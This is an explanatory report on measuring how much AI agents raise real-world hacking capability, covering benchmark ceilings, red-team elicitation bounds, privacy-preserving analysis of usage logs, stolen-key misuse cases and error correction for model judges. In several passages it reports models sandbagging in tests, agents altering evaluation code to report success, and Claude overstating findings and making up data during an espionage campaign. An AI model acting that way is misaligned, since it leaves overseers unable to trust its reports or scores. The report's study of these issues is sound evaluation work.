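The same has happened in exploit writing, where OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the release, gives a score of 39.0% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. A better scaffold could raise the score on the rebuilt benchmark but not on the original, where it is already at the maximum. The difference between 100% and 39.0% also shows that a perfect score on one set of exploit-writing tasks is weak evidence of performance on another.

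A test can stop being useful before the score reaches 100%. If the testers' agent solves 95 of 100 tasks, a better scaffold can add at most five, and some of those may be impossible. Wei and colleagues found 10 unsolvable tasks among the 100 in their high-school set and removed them.

Evaluators can leave room for scores to rise by building harder tasks, adding defenders or lowering the token cap. They can also measure cost instead of success. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both about two and a half times the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. An agent that succeeds in 2 of 10 runs at $10 each costs $50 per success. If users' setup achieved the same result for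 $20, it would be better than the testers' setup, even if both eventually solved every task.

### When a test can limit what users will achieve

The scores above are mostly lower bounds: the model can do at least this much under the conditions of the test. A developer deciding whether to release a model would prefer an upper bound, a level that users won't exceed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what has to be true for an evaluation to provide one. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, has in mind a "red team", a group of testers who try to get dangerous results from the model in place of the users whom the developer is worried about. Its argument depends on five premises:

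1. The test tasks resemble the dangerous task or include easier components of it.
2. The red team is at least as capable as the users it stands in for.
3. The model does not perform worse in the test than it would in deployment.
4. The deployment is stationary, meaning that the model and its environment stay fixed.
5. The developer's estimate of real harm from the test results errs on the side of caution.

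If all five hold, users should cause no more harm than the developer has estimated.

Easier test tasks can put an upper bound on a model's ability only when the model fails them. A model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one of the same kind. But if it takes over the undefended network every time, the developer doesn't learn the limit of its ability. A solved range such as Zero Energy therefore can't provide the upper bound that the argument needs.

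A red team's strength depends on its labour and skill. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled. A red team would compare much less favourably with a state intelligence service that has hundreds of hackers, or if the test lasted only a few days.

A model might also underperform in the test, either deliberately, to appear less dangerous ("sandbagging"), or because it imitates how a person would do the task instead of using a better method of its own. Redwood suggests further training on the dangerous task as one way to bring out hidden ability, but warns that this may fail if testers can't recognise or demonstrate the model's best performance.

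The fourth premise fails when the public keeps publishing better scaffolds. Suppose a red team gets a 30% success rate in January using the best methods available, and no user can do better. In June, someone publishes a scaffold that raises the rate to 60%. The red team may still be more skilled than the users it stands in for, and it can download the new scaffold too. But conditions have changed since the January test, so 30% is no longer an upper bound on users' success rate.

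Redwood acknowledges that a developer probably can't assemble a red team that represents the whole machine-learning research community. It proposes forecasting improvements and repeating the evaluation at intervals, treating the deployment as unchanged in between. The limit then holds only until scaffolds improve by more than the forecast allowed. Redwood also assumes that the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it if a new test gives a worrying result. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, a repeated test can reveal the danger, but the developer can no longer restrict those copies.

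The red team can keep up with published methods by reading the research, but private scaffolds are harder to account for. If a criminal group builds a better scaffold and keeps it secret, repeating the test with public tools will miss the improvement. The developer will have to look for signs of it in how the group uses the model.

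## Reading millions of agent logs without exposing users

The logs that might reveal a private scaffold also hold customers' source code, business plans and medical questions. There are far too many for a developer's staff to read, and few customers would want strangers reading them. Anthropic therefore built Clio, a system that uses Claude to turn conversations into counts. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Anthropic has called the system Anthropic Insights since August 2026.

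### From conversations to counts

A developer could use Clio to study how people use agents for security work. Clio starts with a sample of conversations, and a small model can screen them by answering a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether the user is testing or attacking a computer system. Anthropic screened conversations for US politics this way before the 2024 election.

An analyst then writes a set of questions, called facets, about each conversation. Ordinary code can answer some of them, such as how many messages the user sent. Claude answers the others in a sentence or two, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. For example, it might answer that the user asked for help finding access-control flaws in a web application.

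Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It picks k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

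To name each cluster, Claude compares 50 summaries from inside it with the 50 closest ones outside. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information, then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. The analyst might see "Test web applications for access-control flaws" under the broader heading "Assess the security of computer systems", with a count beside each. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

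Clio's developers tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations that Claude wrote on known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the correct heading out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, it placed 84% under the correct heading out of 18. Overlap among those 18 headings and Claude's tendency to avoid the subjects may have lowered the score.

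Agent runs are probably harder to summarize than these chats. When staff checked 200 real conversations by hand, 96% of the summaries were accurate, and the most common mistake was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation. The cost estimate assumed an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation, whereas an agent can use millions in a run. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that the accuracy figures cover only facets about a conversation's topic. They don't show how reliably Claude could tell whether an agent broke into its target, and a developer would need to know whether it did to estimate realized capability.

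### Privacy tests and privacy guarantees

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained after each step. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. This fell to about 1.5% after Claude summarized the conversations, and to zero in the final cluster descriptions. Claude made these judgements using a separate prompt, and was right on 98% of a test set with known answers.

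In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers design studies with the system. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes projects by METR and by groups at Stanford and Oxford, each using about 250,000 conversations. METR's conversations came from Claude Code. The researchers received only clusters and counts. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results, and they identified nobody.

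Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that this audit assumed too weak an attacker. They attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats they targeted. Anthropic considers attacks of this kind possible but too difficult to be worth the effort.

Differential privacy replaces such tests with a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal. Let M be the procedure that turns conversations into published results, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

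Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, including a conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so a reader learns very little about whether that conversation was in the data. If ε is 2, including the conversation can make a result more than seven times as likely. Developers usually meet the limit by adding random noise to counts, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

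*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a simplified version of Clio. The system adds noise to the clustering and the cluster sizes. It then chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a prepared list and adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the descriptions receives only the keywords.

The privacy guarantee removed a lot of detail. When Liu and colleagues tightened ε from 10 to 2 for the clustering and from 5 to 1 for the keywords, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics that matched the version without privacy noise fell from 72% to 8%. A language model asked to compare summaries from the private and non-private versions chose the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. The remaining summaries were therefore readable, but most topics had disappeared. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds of conversation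 were lost first, though small specialist topics such as exploit writing seem likely to be among them.

URANIA's privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone with hundreds of conversations. Later systems protect all of a user's records together. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes one that Google uses to study its Recorder app. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system processes the data inside secure hardware. Slides from a USENIX computing conference give a user-level ε of 1 for discovering labels.

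*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) instead caps each user's total contribution. If the cap is 5, a person with 500 conversations about exploit writing adds no more than 5 to the total, and the noise is large enough to hide those 5. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and product reviews, not agent logs.

User-level privacy conflicts with the search for the best user, because published results that would look almost the same without one person's records can't show what that person alone achieved. Better algorithms may recover more of the common topics, but they can't remove this conflict.

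### What security work looks like in the clusters

The web-testing cluster might contain 4,000 sessions from 1,100 accounts, and Claude might judge that the agent found a real flaw in 900 of those sessions. If the same cluster had 4,000 sessions and 1,800 apparent successes three months later, the apparent success rate would have doubled, from 22.5% to 45%, without any growth in use. The developer would have good reason to look further, but the cause might be that users had switched to practice websites with planted flaws, or that Claude had started to believe more of the agents' own reports.

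The developer also wouldn't know how many of the 4,000 sessions were crimes. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't determine a user's intentions, and they found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged harmless programming questions about security. Cluster names can also make behaviour sound worse than it is, because the instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly. Anthropic gives the example of ordinary legal guidance being labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". A company's authorised penetration test could similarly end up in a cluster about intrusions.

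Sometimes the tester and the attacker are the same person. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a criminal who had broken into and extorted two companies and claimed rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them. Other criminals used PentAGI, a publicly available agent framework for offensive security work, so the choice of framework doesn't reliably distinguish testers from attackers either.

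This confusion matters less for measuring capability than for catching criminals, because p doesn't depend on the user's intentions. But permission can change the task. If a client gives the tester a login or tells its security team not to respond, the result isn't comparable with a break-in from outside.

Access programmes for verified security workers could help, because the developer knows who holds the account and what work they do, and can ask which scaffold they used, what access the client gave them and whether the client confirmed the finding. The developer can also analyze these users separately, so that people with relaxed safeguards don't distort the success rate for everyone else. However, verifying an account holder doesn't verify each run, and professionals who apply for access aren't typical users. Attackers also have more reason to steal these accounts. Anthropic reports that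 some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

### What the counts miss

Minimum cluster sizes hide small groups of experts. Suppose ten people make 500 runs with a shared private scaffold, and 60% succeed. If a cluster needs 20 accounts, Clio will not show theirs. Anthropic sometimes merges clusters that are too small to publish, but this can also mislead. If the 500 runs join 4,500 ordinary ones with a 2% success rate, the merged cluster shows 390 successes in 5,000 runs, or 7.8%. Nobody could tell from this figure that ten people succeeded in most of their runs. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

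An expert may not be in the sample. If a developer draws 250,000 sessions from 50 million, each session has a 0.5% chance of selection, so an expert who ran 30 sessions has only about a 14% chance of appearing.

Stronger privacy protection could also hide the scaffolds. The Imperial College team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially and to keep such phrases out of descriptions. These changes are reasonable for privacy, but they would remove a useful clue for anyone trying to learn which scaffolds people use.

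The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. Counting accounts would make that one operation look like thousands of users. Anthropic also alleged that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations through Claude. If so, one account could contain requests from many people.

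Clustering can expose an operation split across several accounts if the accounts are used for similar tasks. Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that all requested search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. An intrusion is harder to recognise if one account is used to study the target, another to write code and a third to sort the stolen files, because these requests belong in different clusters.

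Professional users are particularly easy to miss. Clio's published research leaves out business customers, and METR's sample contained only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Security firms with their own scaffolds probably use business accounts or the API. Anthropic found in its autonomy study that API requests can't reliably be joined into sessions. It examines some API traffic in safety investigations, but these exclude certain customers, such as trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data.

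Comparing clusters over time is difficult because k-means creates new ones in each analysis. Anthropic notes that even two analyses of the same data will produce different clusters. For example, 4,000 sessions might fall under "web application testing" in January. In June, 2,500 might fall there and another 2,500 under a new cluster, "login page testing". An analyst who followed only the original name would see a 38% fall, although the combined total had risen by 25%.

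Fixed categories avoid this problem. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to find out what each category contains. Razeghi's method also uses concepts chosen in advance. But a fixed list can't include a technique nobody has thought of yet, so developers also need open-ended clusters. They can also analyze two periods together so that both periods share the same clusters. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release so that it could compare the two.

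Tracking the same users for a year would show more clearly whether their scaffolds were improving, but it would also make those users easier to identify. Anthropic's privacy assessment relies partly on each study using a new random sample and time window. The company says it would revisit the assessment if it supported longer-term research.

### Attacks under a customer's name

Even a complete log can identify the wrong person if an API key has been stolen. An API key is a secret code that lets a customer's software use a model, with the use billed to that customer's account. Anyone who steals the key can use the model on the same account. Anthropic's September 2026 report says this gives attackers "loot" because they can sell the key, "compute" because they can run their attacks at the owner's expense, and "cover" because the activity appears under the owner's name.

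In one case, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a key during an intrusion. They used it for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform, continue an attack on a non-profit organisation, and work on a website that sold stolen payment cards. Anthropic's records would have shown all of this as the key owner's activity.

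A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. A third actor, who had previously attacked hotel booking companies, automatically switched to victims' keys whenever they were obtained. This actor then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. In all these cases the thieves took the keys from customers, and Anthropic's systems weren't breached.

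Suppose a security firm makes 1,000 lawful runs a month and succeeds in 200 of them. A thief with a better scaffold uses the firm's account for another 100 runs and succeeds in 60. The account's success rate rises from 20% to 23.6% (260 of 1,100 runs), as if the firm had improved slightly. If the thief spreads the same runs evenly over ten such firms, each account's rate rises only to 20.4%. The developer has a record of every successful run but can't tell from the success rates that one user is much more capable.

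A further error arises if the firm has permission to use a model with fewer safeguards, because the thief gets that permission too. The developer might then attribute a break-in to better elicitation when the thief had only stolen access to a less restricted model.

Resellers also make it harder to tell who used which model. Anthropic says that fraudulent resellers increasingly depend on stolen access, and replace each key or login once its allowance runs out. Several strangers may therefore work through one customer's account, then move to another's. Some resellers don't supply the model they advertise. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly sent requests to a different model, and also stole its customers' Anthropic logins. A buyer could sincerely but wrongly say that Claude had helped with an attack.

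Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much AI use is mislabelled in these ways, but the supply of stolen access is large. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a collection of data, posted in August 2026, that was stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It included thousands of working session tokens, the files that keep a browser logged in. A thief who copies one needs no password, which Okta says makes abuse harder, though not impossible, to detect. Okta sells login security, so it has an interest in the problem, but ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) reports a similar warning from Anthropic, which found thieves using up Claude customers' allowances.

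### Investigating individual accounts

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety rather than research, it removes some privacy protections. It doesn't apply the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and it can link results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see the results. If a cluster looks suspicious, they can read conversations flagged for breaking the rules and ban the accounts. Anthropic's research teams also report clusters that reveal misuse.

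An investigation can begin with very little evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic noticed "suspicious activity" in September 2025 and traced it to an espionage campaign. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. Investigating such a case can reveal the scaffold, the operator and the targets, which are most of the factors that determine p.

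They can sometimes count failures too. Anthropic identified 42 targets in the French-speaking hacktivist's campaign and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14 of them. Because the hacktivist used stolen keys, an analysis by account would have divided those successes among the keys' owners. This success rate still can't be compared directly with a test score, because the hacktivist chose the targets and their defences varied.

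Investigators learn a lot about a few users who aren't a random sample. For instance, Anthropic had noticed all the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied because of misuse. A careful attacker whose runs resemble ordinary penetration testing may never attract attention, and a lawful tester with an excellent scaffold gives the developer no reason to investigate. To find the most capable users, a developer would have to select accounts by how often their runs succeed, not by how harmful they look. It would probably also need permission to read the logs of customers who had done nothing wrong.

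## Exploit success as a signal

To find users by how often their runs succeed, a developer first has to decide which runs succeeded. Suppose an agent's log ends with the words "the exploit worked". The agent may have broken into a company, or into a practice machine on the user's own laptop, or it may have misread an error message. "Success" can mean any of five things:

1. **Claim:** the agent writes that it succeeded.
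2. **Program output:** a program's output agrees with the claim, for example by showing the contents of a protected file.
3. **Laboratory copy:** the exploit works on a copy of the target that the user controls.
4. **Live target:** the exploit works on a system that somebody else is running.
5. **Goal:** the operator gets what they wanted, such as stolen data or, for a lawful tester, a flaw that the client confirms and fixes.

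This ladder ranks successes by how far they got, not by how hard they were. The actor who logged in to hundreds of firewalls with weak passwords succeeded on live targets, but an exploit that has only worked in a laboratory may have taken far more skill. Pre-release tests mostly measure success on laboratory copies, and a program checks the result. Comparing those test scores with a count of the successes agents claim would make users look more capable than they are.

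### What the log can confirm

The developer can see every claim its model makes, but agents often claim more than they achieved. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data during the Chinese campaign against about 30 organisations. Claude reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

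Program output is better evidence. The scaffold normally sends it back to the model, so the developer receives it too. However, the agent may have written the program that produced the output, and a script can print "access granted" without checking anything. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) prevents this in its tests by generating a new random value for each check, which the agent can return only if its exploit works. It also runs the exploit on an untouched copy of the target, so the agent gains nothing by altering its own copy.

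Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 separately checked steps, because an agent that can only crash a program has achieved much less than one that can take control of it. In a user's log, "the exploit worked" could mean either. A developer can't plant random values in its customers' targets to check which one happened, so it has to rely on whatever output the users' tools produce.

When an exploit works in a laboratory, the log may show that it ran and returned the expected result. But the user could have installed an old version of the product or switched off a defence, and the log may not show whether the laboratory copy matched the real product. The developer may also be unable to tell a laboratory from a live network, as Anthropic found when it studied API tool calls.

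The developer sees an exploit succeed on a live target only if the model takes part in the attack. Once an agent has written an exploit, it is an ordinary file that the user can run against a hundred companies without sending the developer another request. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic found signs that the operators had passed their access on to other teams. Anthropic could have seen those teams' work only if they also used Claude.

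Whether the operator achieved their goal is the hardest thing to confirm. A log may show an agent sorting stolen files, but it probably won't show whether the victim paid a ransom or a vendor accepted a bug report. Confirming those outcomes takes information from outside the developer.

### Two campaigns on the ladder

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report gives figures for two campaigns that reached different levels. A Chinese-speaking group, which the report labels GTG-10007, researched flaws in security products, and a French-speaking hacktivist, labeled GTG-50029, used stolen API keys.

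| Level of success | GTG-10007 | GTG-50029 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim or program output | More than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in one month | No figure |
| Laboratory copy | "Multiple" new vulnerabilities in a security product; working exploits for several families of network and security appliances | A test setup for developing one exploit; no figure |
| Live target | Access to a retailer's production systems; attempts on government appliances, with no outcome given | One exploit worked on at least four websites; internal access at 14 or more of 42 targets |
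| Goal | Student data from an education company; citizens' records from a government agency | An estimated 12 to 26 GB of stolen data |

GTG-10007's "more than a dozen" candidates and "multiple" confirmed vulnerabilities don't give a success rate, because the candidates came from a workflow that examined network appliances, while the confirmed vulnerabilities were in a different product. The workflow included tests on laboratory copies, so some of the candidates may have passed, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

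The group's live intrusions are also weak evidence that its new exploits worked outside the laboratory. It targeted roughly fifty organisations and got into several, but some of its access came from weak or stolen passwords. Anthropic doesn't connect the thefts in the table to the newly found vulnerabilities, so the group may have broken in without using them.

The hacktivist GTG-50029 used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, and it then worked on at least four victims' websites. This is good evidence of a new exploit working on live targets. It doesn't show how reliable the exploit was, because Anthropic doesn't say how many sites the hacktivist tried. Four successes would be a rate of 80% in five attempts but only 1% in 400.

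The figure of 14 out of 42 gives a success rate of at least 33%, but it counts targets that the hacktivist entered by any route, so it measures the whole campaign rather than one exploit. The four websites may be among the 14 targets, so adding the two numbers could count some victims twice. The amount of data stolen shows that the hacktivist got something of value, but it is weak evidence of skill, since one poorly protected database can hold many gigabytes.

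### Scores that overstate and understate ability

Even in a controlled test, a recorded pass or failure can be wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected examples from published evaluations and their own reading of hundreds of logs. Some agents scored too high because they found the answers to capture-the-flag tasks in online articles, and others altered the evaluation code to report success.

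Other scores were too low. Transluce, an AI research organisation, raised performance on a cyber evaluation by 10% just by installing software packages that the scaffold lacked. AISI found that it had underestimated models on another cyber evaluation because they sometimes refused or stopped engaging with the task, which counted as failure. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

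Some of these are errors only in a test. If testers forget to install a package, their score understates what the model can do, but if a user forgets, the agent's failure is part of that user's realized capability. The same is true of refusals, as long as the safeguards that caused them also apply to the user. A scoring bug is an error in both settings.

Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline version of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. They scored each agent by the share of tasks it completed correctly in all five attempts. Across 13 agents, this score averaged 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. These averages are equivalent to 10.4 tasks out of 50 and 10 out of 25, so the agents almost never passed a faulty task consistently. A developer that compared the uncorrected score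 with success in real use might conclude that users had doubled the agent's ability, when the success rate was higher only because the real tasks weren't faulty.

Capturing a flag is also an incomplete measure of a penetration-testing agent, because a real target usually has more than one flaw. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores agents on the vulnerabilities they report instead. It used three practice applications in which experts had identified 108 vulnerabilities. One was a capture-the-flag challenge with 20 known vulnerabilities. Under the usual scoring, an agent that found one route to the flag would get full marks even if it missed the other 19.

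In Conde and colleagues' method, a language model compares the agent's reports with the experts' list and counts each vulnerability once, however often the agent reports it. Experts periodically review reports that match nothing on the list, since some may be real flaws that the list lacks. No agent found every vulnerability in a single run, so the researchers also pooled the findings of three runs. Pooling nearly doubled the share of vulnerabilities that the Strix framework found with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its reports stayed fairly precise. PentAGI, the framework that some criminals in Anthropic's report used, accumulated many more false reports with the same model.

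Developers could apply the rule about duplicates to deployment logs, counting a flaw that an agent reports in ten sessions as one discovery. The rest of the method is harder to copy because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in customers' systems. Without one, developers would find it hard to recognise false reports and could not count the flaws that an agent missed.

### When a model reads the transcripts

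People can't score every log, so developers ask a model to judge whether each run succeeded. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) did this for general use of Claude in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Claude rated 67% of about a million chat conversations and 49% of about a million API records as successful. The researchers compared the chat ratings with a person's on a small set of conversations, and checked the API ratings on internal and artificial data. They describe the results as directionally accurate but not exact.

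Each API record contained one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so a record of an exploit might include the attempt but not the result. Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users succeed more often than API users because they can clarify and correct, and Anthropic (2026) later found that experienced users get successful responses more often. The difference may also be partly because the judge had only one exchange to assess in each API record.

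A judge can miss real successes and it can accept failures. If T is the share of real successes it accepts and F is the share of failures it accepts, then, using the formula in *Noisy but Valid* (2026),

reported success rate = F + (T − F) × true success rate.

Suppose users make 10,000 hacking runs and 2% succeed. If the judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, it accepts 180 of the 200 successes and 490 of the 9,800 failures. The reported success rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 180 of the 670 reported successes, or about 27%, are real.

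The same judge would look excellent if half of all runs succeeded. It would report a 47.5% success rate, and about 95% of the reported successes would be real. A developer that checks its judge on equal numbers of successes and failures can therefore overestimate how well it will count rare exploits.

If T and F are known, the developer can work backwards:

true success rate = (reported rate − F) / (T − F).

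Here the correction gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. It is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that developers should use a judge's measured error rate to correct their results, not just report it beside them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate T and F from a sample that people have labelled.

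The sample of findings used to check a judge has to be large. Conde and colleagues checked theirs on 25 real findings and 25 false ones. On average it made about one mistake, labeling a real finding as a duplicate. That is a good result for their purpose, but a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of false findings would still have a 28% chance of accepting none of the 25. In the example above, most of the successes that such a judge accepted were false.

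Judges can also be much worse than this. Kirgis and colleagues asked two models to find the faulty τ-Bench tasks. The models caught 92% and 96% of the ones the researchers had found by hand, but only 66% and 73% of the tasks the models flagged were on the researchers' list. That list is open to dispute, since another team's manual review agreed with it on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) tested three judges on patches that 35 coding agents had written for 250 software problems. The judges read each patch, and Li compared their verdicts with the software's test results. For the median agent, the judges accepted 40%, 66% and 66% of the patches that failed the tests. A judge of exploits may do better if the log includes convincing program output, but a 5% false-positive rate is an optimistic assumption for one that only reads code.

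### A change in the judge or a change in ability

If the true success rate in the example doubled from 2% to 4%, the reported rate would rise from 6.7% to 8.4%. It would rise by the same amount if the true rate stayed at 2% and the judge began counting 6.7% of failures as successes instead of 5%. The developer couldn't tell from the reported rate alone which had happened.

Developers do change their judges. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify conversations, after using Sonnet 4 for the previous edition of their report. They note that such changes usually have modest effects. An effect of one or two percentage points is modest when the success rate is 67%, but when the rate is 2%, it could hide a doubling or be mistaken for one.

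In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) proposes a way to detect when a judge has changed. The developer keeps a fixed set of human-labelled examples and regularly has the current judge rescore them. The examples never change, so if their scores shift by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed. In experiments on ratings of chatbot answers, the method detected an unannounced model update in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under test. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test as each new result arrives, raised an alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed.

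A fixed set can't reveal errors that arise because the agents have changed. Jiapeng Li found that judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents, even when comparing failures on the same problem. In one case, with a new scaffold and configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell 0.4 percentage points when measured by tests but rose 8.0 and 9.6 points when measured by two judges. This error is particularly serious for anyone trying to detect better scaffolds, because a better scaffold may produce more convincing failures, and the judge would count some of them as successes and overstate the improvement.

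The cause is unclear. Li randomly varied whether judges saw the agent's final message, and seeing it did not detectably increase false acceptance, so more persuasive descriptions by more capable agents may not be the explanation. Using the old version's error rates to correct the new version's score raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5. The judges still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, so they can be useful for finding large differences.

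*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge's error rates generally can't be carried over from one agent to another, and recommends checking a random sample of the runs being judged. This could take a lot of work when exploits are rare. To measure a false-acceptance rate of 5% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 7,300 failed runs, and do so again whenever the agents changed substantially.

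Checking only the runs that the judge accepts takes less work. In the example, reviewers would read 670 logs instead of 10,000 and, if they made no mistakes, find 180 real successes. They would miss the 20 that the judge rejected, so the count would be somewhat low. But a developer needs only a few well-confirmed successes, not an exact rate, to learn whether any user has done something the testers' agent couldn't. Kirgis and colleagues similarly advise that people looking for rare events choose a judge that misses as few as possible and discard the false alarms themselves.

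Reviewers can confirm only what the logs contain. If a log ends when the user downloads an exploit, reviewers can't tell whether the exploit ever worked on a live target.

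## Task length and autonomy as signals

Even when a log doesn't show whether an agent succeeded, it shows how long the agent worked. Developers have reported that agents now work for longer stretches. This doesn't necessarily show greater ability, because task length can mean four different things, only one of which describes how hard the task is.

### Four measures of length

Clock time is measured from the start of a run to its end. The number of actions is how many commands, searches and edits the agent carries out. Token use measures how much text the model reads and writes. Human time is how long an expert would need for the same task without AI, and time horizons use this measure.

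Suppose a company hires a tester to check a web application, and an expert would need four hours to find and confirm its one serious flaw. The table gives invented figures for four runs in which the tester's agent finds that flaw.

| Run | Clock time | Actions | Tokens | Human time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary run | 30 minutes | 60 | 4 million | 4 hours |
| Slow scanner, same commands | 2.5 hours | 60 | 4 million | 4 hours |
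| Many failed commands, repeated | 50 minutes | 110 | 7 million | 4 hours |
| Four sub-agents working in parallel | 12 minutes | 90 | 9 million | 4 hours |

The slow scanner adds two hours of waiting. The sub-agents finish first but use the most tokens, because each must read the same background. The task is equally hard in all four runs.

Real runs vary in the same ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run often reflects error. Across many tasks, token use rises roughly with the time a human would need, but it can mislead in particular cases. For example, runs on the Vending-Bench benchmark exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple.

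Clock time also depends on how the agent works. In a preliminary experiment for *AgentTime* (2026), two agents rebuilt existing programs. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code worked almost five times as long as GPT-5.5 in Codex (85 minutes on average, against 17.5) but passed only slightly more of the tests (65.1%, against 60.5%).

Human time also has to be counted carefully, because many short tasks don't add up to a long one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. By the same rule, logging in to 600 firewalls with weak passwords is a short task done 600 times, even if the campaign lasts for weeks.

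### How long Claude Code works before stopping

In its February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic measured the clock time of each turn in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A session can contain many turns.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

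Turn length rose smoothly across model releases, but it should have jumped after each one if better models had caused all of the rise. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust Claude more and gave it more ambitious tasks, while Claude Code improved. Only the improvement in Claude Code is a change in the scaffold, since greater trust is a change in the operator and more ambitious tasks are a change in the task mix.

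New models could still have had an effect, even though the curve is smooth. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and if users switched to each new model gradually, a sudden gain in ability would appear as a slope.

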